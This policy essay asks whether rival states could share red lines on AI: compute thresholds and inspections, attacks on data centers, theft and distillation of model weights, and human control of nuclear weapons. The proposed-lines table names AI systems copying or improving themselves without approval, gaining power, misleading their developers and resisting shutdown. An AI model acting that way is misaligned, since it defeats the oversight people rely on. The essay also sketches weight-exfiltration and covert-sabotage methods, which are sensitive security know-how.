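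Even with full access, the experts might not agree. Developers following the code of practice for the EU law are supposed to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what those methods are. One reason is that a general-purpose AI system can fail in too many ways to list, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Friendly regulators could tolerate disagreement over methods more easily than rivals could.

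### The red lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed

Two well-known attempts to define what AI should never do or be able to do use no numbers. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to governments, but its organizers suggested eight examples.

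| Kind of line | Beijing statement | Examples from the Global Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A use of AI by people | None | Giving AI nuclear launch authority; killing without meaningful human control; mass surveillance and social scoring; passing AI off as human |
| An act by an AI system | Unduly increasing its own power | None |
| Releasing or deploying a system with a dangerous ability | None | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure; deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction |
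| An ability or other property of a system | Copying or improving itself without human approval and help; substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction; carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself; consistently misleading its developers or regulators about these dangers | Copying or significantly improving itself without permission; being impossible to shut down at once if people lose control of it |

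Some items could go in more than one row, but the two lists clearly differ in emphasis. Four of the five Beijing lines are about what a system can do, which suggests that people in rival countries can agree on capabilities to some extent. But the scientists had to meet to reach that agreement, and they didn't need to say how much help was "substantial" or how much damage was "serious". They also had no power to commit their governments.

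The Global Call's examples are mostly about what people do with AI. The third row shows a compromise that may be useful. Others can see when a system is released, even if they then have to argue about whether it was dangerous enough for the ban to apply. But such a rule leaves a government free to build the same system without releasing it.

Lawmakers show a similar preference. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other places that have no frontier developer. Prohibitions there target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Legislators may find acts easier to fit into existing law, and none of these rules was negotiated between rivals. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues also point out a serious drawback of regulating only acts, which is that authorities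 have to wait for harm before they can enforce anything.

### The case for an inspected number

Even if much of this is right, defenders of numerical limits still have a good argument, because nobody needs to guess a number that is already written down. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number that September, probably because people in the field already knew it.

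The EU's 10²⁵ threshold has been similarly durable. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. This suggests that people can keep focusing on a written number even after it stops measuring what it was meant to measure, which is good for coordination but bad for safety.

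Governments could also watch the largest training sites by satellite, without the host government's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data center with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts of power and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

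So whether satellites can help depends on the limit. The table shows how many H100s, running at half their top speed, a developer would need to reach each amount of compute in 90 days.

| Limit in operations | H100s needed | Could satellites find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | About 260 | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | About 2,600 | Perhaps |
| 10²⁶ | About 26,000 | Probably, unless the owner works hard to hide it |
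| 10²⁷ | About 260,000 | Very probably |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to monitor from space, but it would allow very capable models. A limit of 10²⁴ might be safer, but a developer could break it in an ordinary-looking building. Under either limit, a developer willing to train for more than 90 days could use a smaller site. An analyst could use a site's size and power supply to work out the most computation it might have done, but not how much of that went into training one model.

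Inspectors could fill this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every specialized AI chip would sit in a monitored building. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need. Existing chips would be harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

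They conclude that such a system is technically sufficient for the chips inspectors know about, but that hidden chips become impossible to find as the limit falls. They don't analyze how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes rivals' projects as fairly visible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change.

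An inspected number could therefore be much clearer than a phrase such as "fully autonomous", at least for a while. The superpowers' 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests is a reasonable precedent for rivals accepting a negotiated number. A ceiling on AI training would need more frequent changes. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could restore the old limit by refusing, which would allow the more capable models that could by then be trained under it.

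## Would an attack on a data center cross a recognized line?

An attack on a data center would leave visible damage, so a limit on such attacks would not need inspectors to count computing operations or examine a model. But governments would still have to regard these attacks as different from attacks on other targets. Armed forces bombed data centers in two wars in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether governments see them that way.

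### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS groups its data centers into zones so that one can take over if another fails, but Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the attacks impaired two of the three UAE zones at once. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

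Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. AWS said only that a drone had landed nearby (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the attack was deliberate and meant to identify how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Fars statement is weak evidence of what the drone's operators were aiming at, because a country at war has little reason to admit that it hit something by accident, but it is much better evidence that Iran was willing to be known for attacking data centers.

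The strikes in the UAE were probably deliberate. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and that its drones could easily hit something as large as a data center. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. Iran may also have wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. Iran had launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* suggests that it may have hit these buildings mainly because they were large and poorly defended.

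On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, The Jerusalem Post reported. American or Israeli forces apparently carried it out. Iran claimed further attacks on Amazon's site in Bahrain in April and July. Nobody confirmed the July 21 attack at first, but satellite images showed extensive damage, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent.

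CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. From late September 2026, Russia damaged or destroyed data centers in Ukraine belonging to at least eight companies. Ukrainian drones then shut down a data center run by the Russian internet company Yandex on October 8 and struck Yandex facilities twice more by October 11, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). The following week, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. CEOBS conservatively estimates that there had been 27 attacks on data centers by October 17.

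### How governments responded

None of the governments involved seems to have treated data centers as a special class of target. Iran's leaders described the strike on Bank Sepah mainly as an attack on a bank. The military said the enemy had given it free rein to hit "economic centres and banks" and warned people across the region to stay a kilometer away from banks, according to AFP's *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region* (2026).

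According to CNN, the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's attacks on its neighbors' data centers. That would be retaliation in kind, but the attackers may have had another motive for hitting Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military.

Iran's stated reasons for its own later attacks varied. In April it said it was avenging assassinations, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). On July 21 it said it was retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Three days later it said the site was providing intelligence support to the American military. Iran seems to have used the data center as a convenient target when it wanted to retaliate for something else.

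Russia and Ukraine came closer to retaliating in kind. After the first Yandex strike, President Zelensky said "We hit back," referring to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, which Russia's defense ministry had called "a forced digital detox". Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports that in the same remarks, Zelensky promised to answer two Russian strikes that had killed dozens of people, but said Ukraine would never target children. So he declared a limit that day, but it didn't concern data centers.

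*Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister approved of the strikes and wanted more like them, to protect elections from online manipulation. Zelensky had suggested that the strikes reduced the number of bots on social media, but researchers thought the traffic that disappeared came from Yandex's ordinary web crawlers.

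On November 30 the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him predicting the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Rezaei drew his red line at strikes on Iran and threatened the data centers to deter them.

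Regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States single out data centers as critical or essential infrastructure. But this status mainly affects what owners must do to protect the sites, and doesn't commit any government to a particular response if a foreign military attacks one.

### Sites with both civilian and military users

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies both conditions to data centers. Even if a data center meets them, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

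A data center that ran only military systems, or only systems for shops and banks, would be a fairly easy case, but many commercial sites could be running both. According to Kahn, several news organizations reported that the American military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during its strikes on Iran. But American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its military bases unless they have special authorization, so the sites in the Gulf may not have been doing this work.

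Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. The Intercept (2026) reports that legal scholars think a cloud can become a target when a military runs on it. These views are compatible, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what the computers in the targeted building were doing. An attacker often can't find this out. RUSI notes that cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each customer's data, and that they can move work between sites with little interruption.

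Violations of a rule against attacking civilian data centers are therefore hard to verify, a problem that usually affects capability thresholds. Everyone can see the strike, but whether it broke the rule depends on what the computers inside were running, which is hidden from outsiders. Governments could try to mark protected sites, much as armies mark hospitals with a red cross, but the owner of a marked data center could start running military software there the same day without any visible change to the site.

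A ban on attacking any data center would be clearer because, like the complete ban on gas, it would avoid arguments about exceptions. But armies would have to spare computers that were helping to kill their own soldiers, and they have come to depend more on such computers as they have adopted AI. Neither side in either war seems to have offered to spare them.

The legal position is simpler in peacetime. The United Nations Charter prohibits countries from using force against each other except in self-defense, no matter who rents the computers. Just Security points out that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data center could start a war in the same way, even if the attacker called it a limited measure against one AI project.

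### Three different acts

"Attacking a data center" could mean bombing one during a war, secretly spoiling a training run, or destroying a rival's AI project in peacetime. These attacks differ in how visible they are, how easily the victim can identify the attacker, and whether they have a natural stopping point. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Act | Visibility | Attribution | Natural stopping place |
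| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombing a data center in an open war | High | Usually easy, though the motive may be unclear | Weak, because the two sides are already bombing other infrastructure |
| Secretly degrading a training run | Low | Hard | Very weak, because the damage can range from a slight slowdown to a ruined model |
| Physically destroying a rival's AI project in peacetime | High | Easy for a missile, harder for arson | Strong, because no site has been destroyed before |

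Wartime bombing is visible enough to support a limit, but it isn't distinct from everything else that armies are doing. A government that has already hit power plants, refineries and banks has no obvious reason to spare a building because it contains servers. Attackers may also be encouraged to continue after a first strike, because cloud customers can often cope with losing one data center and a lasting effect requires hitting several.

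Secret interference is a poor basis for a tacit limit. Someone might corrupt a little of the training data, cause occasional hardware faults, or change the software so that the model learns slightly less than it should. The public record would look the same whether no state had ever done this to a rival or several had without anyone noticing.

Arson in peacetime is harder to classify. In October 2026, according to CEOBS, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, amid claims that Russia had commissioned the attack. The target was more likely equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, than anything to do with AI. A successful fire would have been as visible as a bombing, but responsibility for it would have been much easier to deny. A state that wanted to test a limit on physical destruction could start by hiring an arsonist.

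### Sabotage as punishment and as the offense

The deterrence plan MAIM requires states to threaten sabotage, which a limit on attacking AI projects would forbid. If China disabled an American data center to stop an intelligence recursion, it might sincerely claim to be enforcing a line, while the United States might sincerely claim that China had crossed one.

The punishment for an act can be the same act in return, as with poison gas in the Second World War. Rivals could have a similar rule that nobody attacks a data center first. A country whose data center had been destroyed could destroy one in return without abandoning the rule, and both sides would know what had started the exchange.

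This wouldn't be enough for MAIM, because a state threatened under MAIM may not have attacked anything, only developed an AI system that its rivals feared. Rivals could add an exception allowing attacks to stop a recursion, but the limit would be only as clear as their definition of "recursion". A developer that still had people approving its experiments would probably see an attack as unprovoked, while the attacker would think it had acted just in time.

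NATO's Cold War strategy is a better comparison for MAIM's defenders. For decades, NATO kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe with conventional forces, and the tradition of not using nuclear weapons continued throughout. So a taboo against an act can survive even when governments plan to commit that act as punishment for something else, at least while nobody has to carry out the threat.

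The comparison is fair, and it shows that the two ideas don't strictly contradict each other. But a Soviet invasion would have sent tank divisions across a border. NATO would have seen it, the Soviets would have known that NATO saw it, and other countries could have judged whether a nuclear reply was justified. MAIM's trigger may be visible only to a few engineers and perhaps a foreign spy. One side could therefore carry out the punishment before the other accepts that there was an offense, which makes the arrangement much more fragile.

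A strong norm against destroying data centers would also make MAIM's threat of physical attack less believable, because a state developing superintelligence might assume that its rivals wouldn't attack. Repeated attacks have the opposite effect. Iran and Ukraine have used fairly cheap drones to put large sites out of action, which may have made the threat more believable and a general limit on such attacks less likely.

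### Tolerating interference but forbidding destruction

States might tolerate covert interference while treating physical destruction as off limits. MAIM's escalation ladder already separates covert sabotage from physical attack. A victim can also ignore a covert operation more easily than the destruction of a data center.

A cyberattack can also cause physical damage, as Stuxnet did when it broke Iranian centrifuges. Data centers depend on cooling equipment, and an intruder who switched it off remotely could shut the site down and perhaps damage the chips. A rule of "no physical damage" would therefore leave many cases to argue about. "No explosions or fires" is cruder, but two rivals would be more likely to interpret it the same way.

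A harder problem is that the permitted sabotage must be severe enough to deter a project but mild enough for the victim to tolerate. Suppose a state expects to gain *G* by going ahead with a dangerous AI project. Covert sabotage would succeed with probability *p* and inflict a loss of *L*. The threat deters the state only if *pL* is greater than *G*. After an attack, the state might retaliate openly to prevent another one, but that would start a conflict in which it would lose *C*. It will tolerate the sabotage only if *L* is less than *C*. For both conditions to hold, *L* must lie between *G*/*p* and *C*.

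If *G* is 30, *p* is 50 percent and *C* is 100, the victim's loss from sabotage has to be between 60 and 100. If better security cuts the chance of success to 25 percent, the loss has to be more than 120 to deter the project. The victim would rather fight than accept a loss that large, so no amount of sabotage would deter the project without provoking a fight.

Even the first case may be too generous. If sabotage only ruins an AI project, the state that owns it loses the expected gain and whatever it has spent. With a gain of 30 and a 50 percent chance that the sabotage succeeds, the total loss has to exceed 60 to deter the state, so it must have spent more than the 30 the prize was worth. This is unlikely if the prize is superintelligence. Sabotage that the state tolerates might still delay the project, which is useful to a rival that is trying to catch up or wants time to negotiate, but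 it probably wouldn't persuade anyone to stop.

States could increase the penalty by reserving the right to bomb a data center if covert methods failed. But that would remove the limit on destruction and leave only an order in which to use each method. The target would also have reason to treat minor interference as a warning of an air strike. Since an intruder might be there to steal the model, sabotage it, or prepare for a later attack, the target might have trouble deciding which of these it was supposed to tolerate.

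The most workable arrangement may be for rivals to firmly rule out physical destruction in peacetime while sometimes ignoring covert interference that none of them formally accepts. That is much less than the MAIM proposal calls for. Each government would also have to guess how much interference the other would ignore, so even with a clear ban on destructive acts, the limit on lesser interference would be a matter of degree.

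### Did the strikes end a taboo?

It isn't clear that the March strikes broke a taboo. RUSI and others describe them as the first of their kind against commercial cloud sites, but Russia had already fired missiles at government data centers in 2022. Before 2026, few countries had both a strong reason to bomb a commercial data center and a war in which to do it, so the earlier lack of attacks is weak evidence that anyone was holding back.

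In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist Phillips O'Brien draws on the strikes on Yandex and says he thinks that data centers will now count as legitimate targets, and that states will attack them in conflicts short of war too (OBrien, 2026). The evidence supports him fairly well for wars. Two very different conflicts included attacks on data centers within a year, in both directions, and the victims mostly complained about them as they did about other bombing. There is much less evidence so far for his prediction about conflicts short of war.

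There are also good reasons not to apply these cases directly to the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia is far behind in it. Iran hit cloud sites, not a project close to superintelligence. As far as is publicly known, none of the attackers was trying to stop a rival from reaching a level of AI they feared.

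The Yandex strikes are the closest precedent. They hit sites in Russia that housed the company's three supercomputers, which used American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent the strikes. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years, and Ukraine had already struck many other targets inside Russia. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of how Washington would react if a missile from a country at peace with the United States destroyed the leading American AI laboratory.

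An attack on a data center would cross a recognized line, but mainly the older one against attacking another nuclear power's territory. Americans would be furious about a missile strike on any factory in their country, even one unrelated to AI. So if the United States and China don't attack each other's data centers, they may be observing a limit specific to AI or just avoiding war.

The difference matters where the older line offers little protection. That line doesn't clearly cover a corrupted training run. It is also weaker for data centers in other countries, such as the Stargate campus planned in the UAE, which Iran has threatened. Stargate involves several leading American companies, so a rival could seriously damage American AI without attacking American territory. And if the United States and China were already fighting, the line against attacking each other's territory might no longer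 hold. They would need a separate reason to spare data centers, and none has emerged from the wars of 2026.

A limit on attacking data centers could still form after such attacks had begun. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but European armies held back from using it in the Second. Countries at war can also consider protecting a kind of target that they have been bombing for years. In September 2026 the American president proposed that Russia and Ukraine stop striking each other's energy infrastructure, and the Kremlin welcomed the proposal, according to Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026). Someone could propose the same for data centers, though the two sides would first have to decide whether to include the ones their armies were using.

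## Would stealing model weights cross a recognized line?

Copying a rival's model weights is a distinct act, since a state either has the file or doesn't. A rule against stealing weights should therefore be about as clear as a rule against missile strikes on data centers. But stealing secrets is also ordinary espionage, which governments have long tolerated from each other, prosecuting foreign spies while sending out their own. This makes weight theft a hard test of the idea that rivals can agree to prohibit hostile acts more easily than they can agree to limit capability levels.

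### What a thief gets

Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished product than stolen plans for a jet engine, which the thief still has to build. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts, explains that the weights result from everything the developer spent on computation, data and better methods. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 11 trillion words of output.

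A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might infer it from the weights. Chips are probably a bigger obstacle. A government with a stolen model would need many of them to use it as widely as its owner does, and American export controls limit China's access to the best ones.

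Someone who stole a model's weights would not have to respect the owner's safeguards. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, but anyone who had the weights could use all of those features. The owner also can't usefully recover the weights, because it has no way of knowing how many copies exist.

Stealing weights in return would often be pointless for the country with the best model, because it has little to gain from a worse one. The leader would therefore want a rule against theft much more than the follower would, and the follower might prefer no rule.

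### Thefts that nobody notices

An attacker can steal model weights by copying a file, which leaves the original in place. RAND lists 38 methods that could help, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover. The most capable hacking groups usually operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

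The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which helps defenders somewhat. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could send two terabytes in less than six hours. If the developer's hardware capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the transfer would take about 23 days, giving defenders more time to notice. RAND recommends limits of this kind for developers that want to stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Stopping those powers' top-priority operations would require stronger protection.

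A state that wanted to stay near the frontier by theft may also have to steal repeatedly, because models go out of date quickly. For example, if the victim has a 30 percent chance of noticing each theft, and those chances are independent, it has about an 83 percent chance of noticing at least one of five thefts. The chances may not be independent, because an intruder who has found a reliable way in could use it all five times.

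None of the few publicly known cases is a theft of weights by a state. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from someone with legitimate access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case involved a foreign rival, but the United States handled it as an individual's crime.

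As with covert sabotage, little is publicly known about how often states have stolen model weights. The public record is also weak evidence of restraint, since a state that hasn't stolen a model's weights may have tried and failed or lacked the ability.

### From ordinary use to mass querying

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic revealed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security.

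On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The companies reached the models partly through gray-market intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering them.

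Beijing has responded to US accusations in more than one way. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). They were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

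A government that denies an accusation implies that the conduct would be wrong, or at least embarrassing. If it defends the conduct instead, the two sides don't agree on a tacit limit. By September the dispute had moved further from a shared rule, with China threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

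The Chinese regulators had a point about distillation being standard. It is legal and common in other countries too, and Chinese researchers have openly described using it. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a model made by Alibaba. The table lists conduct ranging from ordinary use of a rival's model to theft of its weights.

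| Conduct | Example | Difficulty with drawing a line here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a rival's model as a customer | Asking it to fix some code | Hardly anyone would call this theft |
| Training on a modest number of its answers | The 5,000 answers from o1 | The technique is legal and widespread |
| Buying records of other people's conversations with it | Data sold by a third party | The buyer may have no contact with the model's owner |
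| Querying it on a huge scale, against the owner's terms | The 16 million exchanges with Claude | "Huge" is a matter of degree, and the owner can change its terms |
| Copying the weights | A break-in, or a bribed employee | The owner may never find out |

### Where a line could hold

The exchanges with Claude outnumbered the answers from o1 by more than 3,000 to one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million training queries linked to Alibaba, about nine times the number of those exchanges. No number between 5,000 and 151 million stands out as a place to set a limit. So although distillation is an act, a limit on its amount has the same problem as a limit on capability.

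The American agencies accept that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a legitimate and useful technique. They object to doing it in an "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" way on an industrial scale, so a Chinese company has to guess how much is too much. The simplest rule would be never to train on a rival's outputs, which the agencies didn't ask for. That rule would have been hard to keep, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that a developer could break it by accident.

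A rule against fraudulent accounts would be clearer, since lying about one's identity is different in kind from heavy use. But it would mostly enforce terms that private companies wrote for their customers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to treat either contract as a limit between states. A developer could also follow the rule and buy conversations from a third party, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct querying.

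Copying the weights is the one act in the range that clearly differs from the rest, because the thief gets the whole model. Querying a model yields only samples of what it can do, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. If Chinese regulators meant what they reportedly said in Chengdu, a break-in to copy weights would be the plainest example of the theft they were willing to act on. But this is one American official's account of a private meeting, which is weak evidence of a shared understanding.

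Stealing model weights would cross the clearest line, since everyone could agree on what it means to copy them, but it is also the hardest act for outsiders to see. Even the victim might not know that it had happened. By contrast, a company can count suspicious queries, even if nobody agrees on how many are acceptable.

Distillation may also affect how much a rival wants to steal weights. American officials reportedly believe it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several factors. If the officials are right, Chinese companies can get much of what they want without stealing weights. The American agencies now advise developers to block mass querying and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. If this works, stealing weights will become more attractive.

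### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

The United States and China have tried before to separate acceptable spying from unacceptable theft. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly support others who did. The commitment had no treaty or inspectors behind it, and it left both countries free to spy for national security.

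The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' announcement, so the understanding may have helped but can't have started it. In May 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, which may have discouraged officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would have lowered FireEye's count.

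The restraint didn't last. In November 2018, *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller 2018) cited evidence that hackers based in China had kept taking secrets from American businesses, universities and defense companies. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that US officials said violated the 2015 commitment.

Fischerkeller blames the failure on the method, arguing that explicit negotiation doesn't suit a contest in which states hack each other all the time. But the line itself was also poor. It depended on the purpose of a theft, so two groups of hackers could take the same files in the same way and only one would have broken the rule. Fischerkeller's analysis of American policy supports this explanation. He faults a declared limit on the "significant misappropriation" of trade secrets because "significant" is ambiguous,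 and an ambiguous limit would be hard to keep however the two sides had reached it.

A line based on purpose would be even weaker for model weights, because the same model can write advertisements and search for flaws in an enemy's networks. A government that stole its weights could say it was assessing a military threat, and this might be true even if a company in its country later used the model to win customers.

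### Bargaining through hacking

Fischerkeller would rather have states bargain through their hacking operations. He calls this constant hacking an "agreed competition", adapting an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Without signing anything, each side sees what the other does and tolerates, and both gradually learn which operations are within the rules. The outermost rule seems to be that no operation should do as much damage as an armed attack, because that could justify a war. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted a strategy of continuously contesting its opponents' operations, called "persistent engagement". Fischerkeller expects this to help both sides learn the rules.

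Fischerkeller builds on Schelling's account of tacit understandings between the superpowers around 1960. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of lines that the Soviets could presumably recognize and monitor, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. Schelling noticed that these understandings were more about what the United States did with its weapons than about which weapons it had. Fischerkeller concludes that states are likewise more likely to reach understandings about how they use their hacking capabilities than about which ones they possess. He was not writing about AI, but his conclusion is very close to the claim that AI rivals would draw their lines at hostile acts rather than at capability levels.

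Fischerkeller's theory seems at first to permit weight theft, because copying a file destroys nothing and kills nobody, so it stays far below the level of an armed attack. He suggests that China might tolerate foreign spying on the systems that censor its internet, but object to anything that disabled or altered them. Rivals could treat AI projects the same way, tolerating the theft of weights but not the sabotage of training. However, a victim that found an intruder might not know whether to expect theft or sabotage.

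He also gives examples of targets that states could put off limits even to spies, such as the global financial system and the networks that carry nuclear launch orders. A rule against hacking frontier AI developers would be similar and just as simple. But all nuclear powers have reason to want launch orders to stay reliable, while a country that is behind in AI has good reason to want access to the leader's models.

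Fischerkeller's theory contains one argument for excluding theft from agreed competition. Such competition lasts only while no state feels compelled to use force to reverse its decline. A government that depended on its lead in AI for its security might react much more harshly to a stolen model than to stolen plans for a jet, especially if officials believed that one model could decide the balance of power.

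The same belief could also make tolerating theft the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason both to spy and to intervene militarily. A state that can copy the leader's model has less need to bomb the leader's data centers. Whether theft would make war more or less likely therefore depends partly on which side is more frightened, the one losing its lead or the one trying to catch up.

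Theft is also hard to use for bargaining because the victim may never see it. The bomber patrols could communicate a limit because the Soviets could watch them, but a hacker who steals weights tries to leave no trace. If the hacker succeeds, the thief learns only that there was no response, and may take that as permission. If many thefts go unnoticed, states could come to see stealing weights as acceptable even if every victim would have objected.

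The response to distillation so far fits agreed competition. Washington has publicly accused the companies, advised developers on defending themselves and, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, sent a diplomatic cable with a worldwide warning. None of these measures treats distillation as anything close to an armed attack. Fischerkeller accepts that rivals may contest some kinds of operation indefinitely without agreeing on a limit. Weight theft seems likely to be contested in the same way, at least while governments see a stolen model as a costly loss rather than a threat to their survival.

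A tacit limit might form more easily around publishing stolen weights. Anyone could download the published file, and the owner could check it against the original. If the model were dangerous enough, both governments would also have reason to fear its release, because criminals and hostile groups would get it too. It would still be hard to tell who was responsible. A state that wanted to ruin a rival's AI companies could have someone else post the file and then blame a careless employee.

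## How firm is the line against AI control of nuclear weapons and major military operations?

The American and Chinese governments have come closer to drawing a shared line on AI control of nuclear weapons than on data centers or model weights. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and Xi had agreed on something similar for other major military operations. Both rules concern acts, and neither includes a way to check compliance.

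### What each government has said

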